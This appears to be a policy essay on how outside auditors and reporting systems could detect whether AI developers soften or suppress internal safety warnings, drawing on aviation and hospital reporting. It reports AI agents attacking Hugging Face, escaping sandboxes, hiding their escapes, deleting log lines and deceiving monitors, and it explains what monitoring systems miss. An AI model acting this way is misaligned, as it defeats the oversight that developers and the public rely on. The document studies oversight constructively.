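Outsiders had unusual access to OpenAI's records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify questions about the data and run more experiments, then to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

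The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. An audit of a large company's chat messages would face the same problem.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repairs, and earlier incidents during training. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000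 in free computing credits.

METR disclosed in a footnote that its investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, but the same problem could affect any auditor who depends on invitations. The concern was about future access rather than legal liability, but an evaluator who softens its wording to protect that access is doing something similar to the filtering it would look for inside the company.

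In six days, the investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did. But they did not study how OpenAI's staff had handled warnings, so their report is not evidence for or against legal filtering.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said these evaluators would be able to follow decisions about models, speak directly to employees and report incidents. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information they should see. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

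In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes further terms. METR can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, including customer data, model architecture and legally privileged communications. METR may comment publicly on whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

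METR began working at Anthropic on 12 August. By the end of October its staff had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this assessment Anthropic had a broader right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

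That table is a useful precedent for an audit of escalation records because it shows readers how much of METR's conclusion depends on evidence hidden from them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

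Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has the strictest published rule on using what employees tell it. It cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

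This rule is defensible, since a remark over lunch may be wrong and an attestation can prevent a false accusation. But it also makes it hardest to report the filtering that leaves the fewest traces. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager asked her to phone in a concern instead of writing it down. If no document records the call and OpenAI won't attest to her account, Apollo cannot publish it.

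Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

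*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will receive a version that management has not redacted.

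None of the published terms mentions escalation records. The table lists the closest material in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Closest material to an escalation record |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Agents' behaviour in the July attack | Agents' messages and transcripts; OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | How much AI speeds up research | Staff interviews and the private risk report |
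| METR at OpenAI, from November | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Monitoring records for that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Whether models work against their developer | Behaviour flagged by monitoring systems, and records of changes to training |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Quality of OpenAI's tests | Documents arguing that a model is safe |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | The internal workings of models | None named |

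The monitoring records in Apollo's and METR's agreements cover what a model did. They could show that an agent had left its sandbox, but not what happened to the engineer's message reporting it. Anthropic's broad arrangement with METR comes closest to allowing an escalation audit, because METR's staff use internal tools and can talk to employees. So far METR has used this access to study how fast AI is advancing, not how Anthropic handles flags.

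*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for giving outside evaluators deeper access, because many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model, including how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Escalation records would show that response more directly than any test of a model.

### California's subpoenas

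A state can demand a company's records without its invitation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 after a series of incidents involving its models. In November, Bonta sued the company for endangering and misleading the public.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents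 in general terms.

If that description is right, the state received almost nothing that could reveal filtering. A message to an outside company goes out after staff have graded the incident and lawyers have probably reviewed the wording. To find out whether anyone softened a warning, investigators would need the earlier internal messages.

These are allegations, and California still has to prove them. According to Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the July attack. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks. Internal tickets and chats from June could help settle this. If an engineer flagged an escape and someone closed the ticket, the company had a warning that it did not act on. If no such ticket exists, either nobody noticed an escape or nobody recorded it.

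The 80 losses of control would be most useful as a starting list for auditors, who could look for the first message in which an employee described each one. The count does not show that OpenAI concealed reportable incidents, because SB 53 requires a report only in narrow circumstances.

OpenAI was reportedly less open with the state than with METR, which called the company very forthcoming and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR was asking, under agreed terms, about agents' behaviour. The state was gathering evidence for possible penalties, which gives a company good reason to be more guarded. Investigators who can compel disclosure have a right to ask for the escalation record, but the company may then involve more lawyers in deciding what they receive.

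### What privilege hides from auditors

Even a cooperative company may refuse to show auditors its communications with lawyers, because sharing privileged documents with an outsider can waive the privilege, and a plaintiff could then demand them. Auditors are therefore least likely to see the strongest evidence of motive, such as a lawyer's instruction to remove a phrase because of SB 53.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* explains that a communication is privileged only if its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice, so copying in a lawyer is not enough. An engineer's message to her team about a sandbox escape would probably fail that test even if a lawyer received it too.

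In a copyright case about Meta's Llama models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recognized that privilege can cover one part of a mainly business document. This suggests that auditors could ask for tickets with only the legal passages blacked out, instead of accepting that the whole ticket is off limits.

An engineer who asks a chatbot to help write a ticket may leave an early draft that auditors can read. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege did not protect documents a defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude. The defendant conceded that no lawyer had told him to use it, and Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if one had. The law firm Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) advises people working at a lawyer's direction to say so in the prompt. If a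 company told all its engineers to add a line about legal advice to such prompts, auditors should ask why.

Auditors can learn a good deal from a log of withheld documents, even if it discloses no legal advice. Debevoise recommends that these logs state the basis for each claim of privilege clearly and accurately. Suppose the auditors trace 150 flags from the year before a reporting law and 150 from the year after. The number of flags with at least one withheld document rises from 12 to 45, and the typical time between the first message and a lawyer's appearance falls from nine days to one.

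A new law raises legal questions, so some increase in lawyers' involvement is natural. The auditors can check which flags account for it. If lawyers mostly joined flags that might be reportable, the need for legal advice is a good explanation. If they joined trivial flags just as often, the company may have been sending concerns to lawyers out of habit. The auditors can also check the order of the documents. If a flag's history begins with a withheld message to a lawyer and a mildly worded ticket follows two days later, that message may contain the original warning. The auditors can then ask the engineer what she saw, because privilege protects what she told the lawyer but not the facts.

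### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes its title from a common criticism of the new arrangements, that an evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a company badge and still be unable to establish anything. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

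More access would not solve the whole problem. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also considers expertise and repeatable tests important. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove.

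Escalation records are easier to check than predictions about a future model. An auditor can establish that someone lowered a grade on 12 May and that nobody had attached new evidence. But two competent auditors could still disagree about whether the original grade was too high. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as weakening a warning, then mark the same records independently. If they disagreed about a third of the edits, a finding that 2 per cent of records were altered would mean very little.

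Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by developers, and warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could, for example, claim that nobody lowers a severity grade without recording new technical evidence. Auditors could disprove that claim by finding one ticket where someone had done so. A promise to take every concern seriously would be too vague for auditors to test, however many records they read.

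## The view that reports should be protected rather than inspected

People who hold this view think that inspection causes some of the filtering it is meant to find, because engineers who know that auditors will read their tickets may start writing for the auditors. The invented engineer expected only colleagues to see her message, so she told them that the agent had hidden its escape. If she had expected an outside evaluator or the Attorney General to read it, she might have chosen a milder word than "hidden" or phoned instead, and the company's lawyers would have had more reason to suggest doing so. The auditors would then find clean records and conclude that nothing was wrong. Instead of inspecting safety reports, people who hold this view would keep them confidential and promise not to punish the people who make them.

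Denmark provides some evidence for this. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, states that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The presentation gives no absolute figures for those years, but it mentions no other change that would explain so large a fall.

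The Danish reports had become available to the press. Staff may be less afraid of an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An audit also cannot change what people have already written, so the first audit could find frank records even if later ones did not.

In *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Hudson gives several reasons why people in aviation stay quiet. They may fear looking unprofessional, bringing unwelcome news to people in authority, or being prosecuted for something they voluntarily admitted. Immunity addresses only the fear of prosecution. Confidentiality may help with the others, but not if managers ignore the news.

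### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had reported a similar problem in October, but the information had stayed inside the airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year and then asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

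Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA voluntarily. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. It removes all identifying details, including company names (NASA, 2021), and destroys the original. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that could identify anyone involved, and NASA may not release it.

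The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot recalls filing a report after straying into controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. Nothing dramatic happened, and near misses of this kind often go unrecorded.

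NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. This growth is weak evidence about the effect of protection, because there was no earlier, unprotected version of the system for comparison. Filing online has made reporting easier, and some airlines' own programmes now send reports to NASA electronically. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. The yearly total fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset.

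### Denmark's 2001 law

Fear of punishment kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). In 2000 the chairman of their association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

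The new law made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report. In return, people who report within 72 hours face no prosecution or disciplinary action for what they describe, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law exempts reports from freedom of information requests and makes it an offence to breach their confidentiality. At Naviair, the air traffic control provider, supervisors put reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators can give managers a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. An employer can still retrain a controller or take them off certain duties, but not as a punishment.

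Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. The group's figures for losses of separation give a fairer comparison, because most of the other reports were about kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase in flight reports, which pilots had also filed under the old system, at more than 75 per cent.

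Several things changed at once. Reporting became a legal duty, the authority issued lists of what to report, and Naviair briefed its controllers, introduced electronic forms and set up a new investigation department. The increase outlasted the launch, since the authority was still averaging about 3,700 reports a year by March 2007. But the earlier fall is better evidence for the view, because the main known change then was that outsiders could read the reports.

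Pilots and controllers feared personal penalties, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. An AI engineer who reports a sandbox escape faces no comparable penalty under SB 53, which fines the company, so immunity for the engineer would not remove the lawyers' reasons for caution. American hospitals are a closer comparison, because the law protects the institution's own reports from lawsuits.

### The Patient Safety Act

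The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and suggests improvements. A document is privileged if the hospital prepared it for the organisation, sent it, and could use it to improve care. With limited exceptions, courts cannot order the hospital to hand it over. The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record or information the hospital keeps separately.

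A recent Kentucky case shows the limits of this protection. In May 2022 Marietta Jones fell on her way to the bathroom in a Paducah hospital and broke her hip. Her illness had left her confused, and she could not remember the fall. When she sued, the hospital withheld an 8-page incident report, written the same day, and a 40-page root cause analysis. The trial judge noted that her medical record did not show where or how she had fallen, and ordered the hospital to release the facts in both documents.

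The state's Supreme Court partly disagreed. Justice Bisig (2025), in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, held that the privilege covered the whole root cause analysis, including its facts. The privilege did not cover the incident report, because state regulations required the hospital to track incidents anyway. Jones could still seek the facts by other means, such as questioning witnesses.

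A similar law for AI would probably protect a later analysis of how the agent got the stray password, but not the 15-day report to California. Unlike the findings of a lawyer-run breach investigation, that analysis could list recommended repairs and go straight to the engineer's team.

There is no good count of hospital reports from before and after the Act. The US health department's inspector general concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that the programme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. The national database received 200,110 reports in 2022, from only three patient safety organisations, while one organisation told the reviewers that it alone collects 500,000 a year. The inspector general had earlier found that 25 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, barely lower than the 27 per cent in 2008, and that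 hospitals' own systems had missed about half of the harmful events.

Supporters of protection can reply that hospitals never fully trusted the privilege, so the Act was a poor test. The courts have given hospitals reason to doubt it. A Pennsylvania court refused to protect either an event report or a root cause analysis (Presnell on Privileges, *Appellate Court Rejects PSQIA Work-Product Privilege for Hospital's Event Report*, 2020). An Illinois appeal court upheld the privilege and openly disagreed with Florida's Supreme Court (Henry, *Hospital incident reports at risk of discovery in Illinois*). Patient safety organisations and experts told HHS OIG that mistrust of the privilege makes some providers less willing to report. That evidence comes from a small number of interviews, but it fits what happened in Denmark, where reports fell by half after the authority had to reveal their contents.

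### What protection can hide

Protecting reports can also become a way to filter them. Patient safety advocates told HHS OIG that some hospitals may be reporting events to a patient safety organisation solely to keep them from patients and families. OIG did not establish whether this happens. At an AI developer, managers could send every awkward flag to a protected channel, which would have much the same effect as addressing it to a lawyer.

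The usual reply is that the law should protect the report but not the underlying facts. When it issued rules under the Patient Safety Act, the US government noted that the original records behind a protected document usually remain available for other reporting requirements (Federal Register, 2008). In the sandbox case, regulators could still inspect the server log even if they could not inspect the analysis of it.

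This works only if somebody has recorded the facts elsewhere. Jones could not remember her fall and her medical record did not describe it, so it mattered that the court left the incident report unprotected. If an agent deletes its own log lines and no other log exists, the engineer's account may be the only record of what she saw. A regulator could question her, but only if it knew there was something to ask about. A law could address this by protecting an analysis only if the company also keeps an ordinary, unprotected ticket that gives the date, the systems involved and what the model did.

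More reports do not necessarily improve safety, either. According to an older article by InvestigateWest, NASA fully processed only 20 per cent of the reports it received, and its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports rose sharply. But NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

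In Denmark, early reports drew attention to aircraft entering runways without permission, and the authority ran a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen sees this as gradual improvement, which is reasonable because the total number of reports stayed high, so pilots had not simply stopped reporting.

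### The gap between two channels

A protected channel could also help detect filtering. If engineers tell an outside body about models that deceive their monitors, but those concerns rarely appear in the developer's own tickets, something is probably keeping them out.

A better test compares two kinds of concern rather than total numbers, which would be misleading because people may use a protected channel for anything awkward. One kind should matter legally, such as a sign that a model deceived its developer, which could fall under SB 53. The other should have little legal weight, such as an alarm that failed during a routine check. Suppose that in one year an outside body receives 40 protected reports of each kind from a developer's staff and checks whether the company has a ticket for each event.

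| | Signs of deception | Routine alarm failures |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reports | 40 | 40 |
| Company has a ticket for the same event | 12 (30%) | 28 (70%) |
| Ticket is milder than the protected report | 6 of 12 | 4 of 28 |

The alarm failures show how often a concern misses the ticketing system for everyday reasons, such as an engineer fixing the problem at once. If signs of deception had reached the tickets at the same rate, there would be 28 matches instead of 12, so about 16 are missing. The gap is 40 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent range of 20 to 60, so chance is a poor explanation. The last row is a check for rewording, but its numbers are small.

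A gap like this would not prove a legal motive, since deception is also harder to be sure of than a broken alarm and more embarrassing if the press hears about it. The outside body could ask people why they had not opened a ticket. If the channel existed before a new law took effect, the body could also check whether the gap widened afterward. It is too late to do this for SB 53, but not for an amendment that widens the reporting duty.

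The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because staff who distrust both channels will use neither. A popular protected channel could also create a gap by itself, if engineers started reporting problems to the outside body instead of to their own company. The reporting form should therefore include a question about whether the person would have opened a ticket if the protected channel had not existed.

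The test also requires allowing some inspection. NASA could not run it with its present method, which removes company names and destroys the original reports. An outside body would need some access to the tickets and would have to match reports to them before deleting any identities. If the developer supplied only the date, system and category of each ticket, the outside body could fill in the second row of the table but not the third.

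### Proposals for AI developers

SB 53's anonymous channel does not offer this kind of protection, since the developer runs it and a court may be able to obtain what staff submit. Several groups have proposed something closer to NASA's system. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a confidential national hub where only the hub's staff would know who sent each report. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a voluntary hub inspired by NASA's.

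*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on protecting companies. It proposes that developers share safety information, including near misses, with government, independent experts and one another. Experts and competitors could receive potentially damaging reports without the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would know which company sent them. If reporting became compulsory, the law could include safe harbours that protect companies from liability for taking part.

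Safe harbours address the motive behind legal filtering more directly than immunity for individuals would. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Neither a survey nor an audit of tickets would easily detect that, because there would be no concern to raise. Three of the paper's ten contributors, including one of its lead authors, did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from less liability. A broad safe harbour could also leave people unable to sue when a model harms them.

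*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before SB 53 passed, also recommended safe harbours, but for outside researchers who test models. It recommended these alongside whistleblower protections for employees and a system for reporting harmful events.

A newer proposal, SAFE, followed the July attack on Hugging Face. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, lists SAFE's deadlines, which include a confidential report within four business days and public preliminary findings within 30. It points out that SAFE has no independent body to hold the reports, no immunity from enforcement and no legal safe harbour. Because some findings would be public within a month, a company's lawyers would have good reason to control the wording from the start.

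### Whether outside reading silences staff

The number of Danish reports fell after the press gained access to them, and cybersecurity lawyers worry mainly about courts seeing their clients' records. Neither case involved a reader who had promised confidentiality, so neither shows whether AI engineers would write less if an auditor read their reports. Many hospital staff doubt that their employers will act on concerns. If engineers share that doubt, some may write more when they know that someone outside the management chain will read their reports.

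A developer could test whether outside auditing discourages staff from filing safety tickets. It could tell a random half of its technical teams that auditors will read their tickets, and wait until the following year to include the other half. Machine logs record sandbox escapes whether or not staff report them, so the company could calculate what share of the logged escapes had been written up. If auditing does discourage reporting, that share should fall in the audited teams but not in the others, and the audited teams should send more reports to a protected channel, if there is one.

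Suppose staff normally write up 60 per cent of logged escapes and the audits reduce this to 45 per cent. The developer would need about 170 logged escapes in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the escapes came in clusters. Several developers might have to pool their results.

The experiment would be more useful if it also varied what the auditors could do with the tickets. Some teams could be told that the auditors must keep everything confidential, and others that the auditors may pass serious cases to the state. If only the second group wrote less, the remedy would be to limit how outsiders use the records, without stopping them from reading them. However, engineers on different teams talk to one another, so caution could spread to unaudited teams, which would make the results understate the effect.

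## Telling silence from safety, and the law's effect from other causes

Machine logs can also help show whether a fall in flags, like the invented developer's from 400 to 220, means that less went wrong or that staff reported less of it. Flag counts alone can't settle this, but logs can provide an independent count, meaning a tally of events that doesn't rely on staff reports.

Layoffs or a harsh manager can also stop staff from raising concerns, so attributing their silence to a legal reporting duty takes separate evidence, even when the silence itself is clear.

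### What hospital reporting systems miss

Hospital researchers have often checked staff reports against an independent count. In a 2011 comparison, David Classen and colleagues had reviewers read the files of 795 patients at three large American hospitals. The reviewers looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote, and then checked whether the patient had been harmed. They found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

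The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) made similar comparisons with national samples. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, started from harm that reviewers had already identified among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The office asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events and estimated that their systems had captured 14 per cent. Administrators said staff had not seen another 61 per cent as reportable. Staff commonly reported events like the remaining 25 per cent but had not reported these.

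The office repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals returned surveys covering 266 harmful events. Their systems had missed 49 per cent of the events, and the office could not tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent. The hospitals therefore captured between 35 and 51 per cent, well above the earlier 14 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from a broader definition, since HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) covers other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

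Fear does not seem to explain most of the missing reports. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, and recording another 18 per cent was not standard practice. The inspector general often traced both reasons to narrow definitions of harm. The 25 per cent in the earlier study is closer to what people usually mean by silence, though some of those staff were probably too busy to report. These explanations came from the hospitals, and a hospital that preferred not to know about harm would also find it convenient to say that staff didn't think an event counted.

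An AI developer that wrote up only a third of its sandbox escapes would thus be doing about as well as American hospitals, and the figure alone would not suggest legal filtering. A sudden fall in that share would be more informative, as would a narrower definition of "incident" that the lawyers wrote soon after a reporting law passed. Engineers who followed that definition would leave events out in good faith.

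A separate memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, followed 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside authority, and they reported five. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat the number of reports a government receives as a count of the incidents an organisation knows about.

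### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Reviewers can check hospital reports because every patient has a file. But a large developer's agents may complete millions of runs, far too many for people to read, and monitoring software will miss some of what goes wrong. Capture-recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish by netting some, marking them, putting them back, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

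At a developer, one list holds the events that staff reported and the other holds the events that monitoring software found. Suppose staff report 60 events in a year, monitors find 90, and 30 events are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 30 of the 90 that the monitors found, or a third. If they also reported a third of the events that the monitors missed, their 60 reports are a third of everything that happened, so the total is 180. As a formula,

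estimated total = (events staff reported × events monitors found) ÷ events on both lists,

which here is 60 × 90 ÷ 30 = 180.

A year later staff report 40 events, monitors again find 90, and only 15 are on both lists.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reported | 60 | 40 |
| Monitors found | 90 | 90 |
| On both lists | 30 | 15 |
| Estimated total | 180 | 240 |
| Estimated share that staff reported | One third | One sixth |
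| Estimated number on neither list | 60 | 125 |

On these estimates, the number of events rose by a third, but the share that staff reported halved, so the number of reports fell by a third. Anyone who saw only the reports would think that things had improved.

The estimated totals are rough, with approximate 95 per cent ranges of about 140 to 215 in the first year and about 155 to 310 in the second, so the rise could easily be chance. The share that staff reported fell from 30 of 90 to 15 of 90, and this fall is less likely to be chance. It is a drop of 17 percentage points, with a range of roughly 4 to 29. An analyst who only wants to know whether staff have become less likely to report can use that share without relying on the estimated totals.

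### When the two lists are not independent

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, some events are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose a developer has 300 events in a year, of which 100 are obvious and 200 are hidden. Staff report 50 of the obvious events and monitors find 80, with 40 on both lists. Staff and monitors each find ten of the hidden events, with none in common. The staff list again has 60 events and the monitors' list 90, but 40 are now on both. The formula gives a total of 135, less than half the true number, which would mean that staff reported 44 per cent of events when they actually reported 20 per cent.

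When both lists are more likely to include the same events, the estimated total is too low and staff look more open than they are. The estimate is too high when an event on one list is less likely to be on the other. For example, engineers might not open a ticket for an escape if they know the monitor has already sent an alert about it. This reduces the overlap, which raises the estimated total and makes staff look less open than they are.

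The invented developer's second year may be an example of this. Staff filed 20 fewer reports, and 15 of those 20 would have concerned events that the monitors also found. Reports of events that the monitors missed fell only from 30 to 25. Legal caution would probably have reduced both kinds. Before concluding that staff had become less willing to report, an analyst should check whether teams began receiving the monitors' alerts that year, and should look separately at events where the alert went to somebody else.

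A third list makes it possible to check whether the first two are independent. Suppose outside companies complain about 30 events, of which staff had reported 10 and monitors had found 15. If the staff and monitor lists were independent, about 10 × 15 ÷ 30 = 5 of the 30 events would be on both. If nine are on both, staff and monitors tend to catch the same events, and the estimated total is probably too low.

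Missed matches and false alarms also distort the estimate. If whoever compares the lists misses five of the 30 matches in the first year, because a ticket has a vague title or the wrong date, the estimate rises from 180 to 216. Legal filtering by rewording makes a ticket harder to match, so a person who has read the full text should do the matching. If 20 of the monitors' 90 events are false alarms, the correct estimate is 60 × 70 ÷ 30 = 140.

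### Why AI developers suit this test

A hospital has to pay people to read its files, whereas at an AI developer, software already records much of what agents do and other software reads the records. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its internal coding agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that the monitor reviews each interaction, including the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used, within 30 minutes and assigns a severity level. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported through formal channels, as well as others that nobody had reported.

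OpenAI has already compared the events its staff reported with those its monitor flagged, apparently to see how good the monitor was. The same comparison could measure how much the staff report. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports about 1,000 moderate alerts over roughly five months, out of tens of millions of agent runs, and none at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. An analyst would remove those, then calculate the share of the remaining alerts that employees had also reported.

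However, if every staff report is also on the monitor's list, the formula's estimated total equals the number of events on that list, which would implausibly mean that the monitor missed nothing. More likely, employees formally report the conspicuous cases, which are also the ones a monitor finds most easily. The July attack on Hugging Face is another reason to doubt that the monitor catches everything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. The coding monitor is for standard internal deployments, so it may not have covered that test.

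The same Decoder article describes a METR proposal that would make the second list more reliable. METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or review those investigations. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. A METR report published in May 2026 had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers.

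METR's purpose is to find out why agents misbehave, but a log with consistent rules for what goes in it would also help show whether employees speak up, provided that some entries came from sources other than staff reports. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. In September 2026 it published six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour, and it plans to track such behaviour regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

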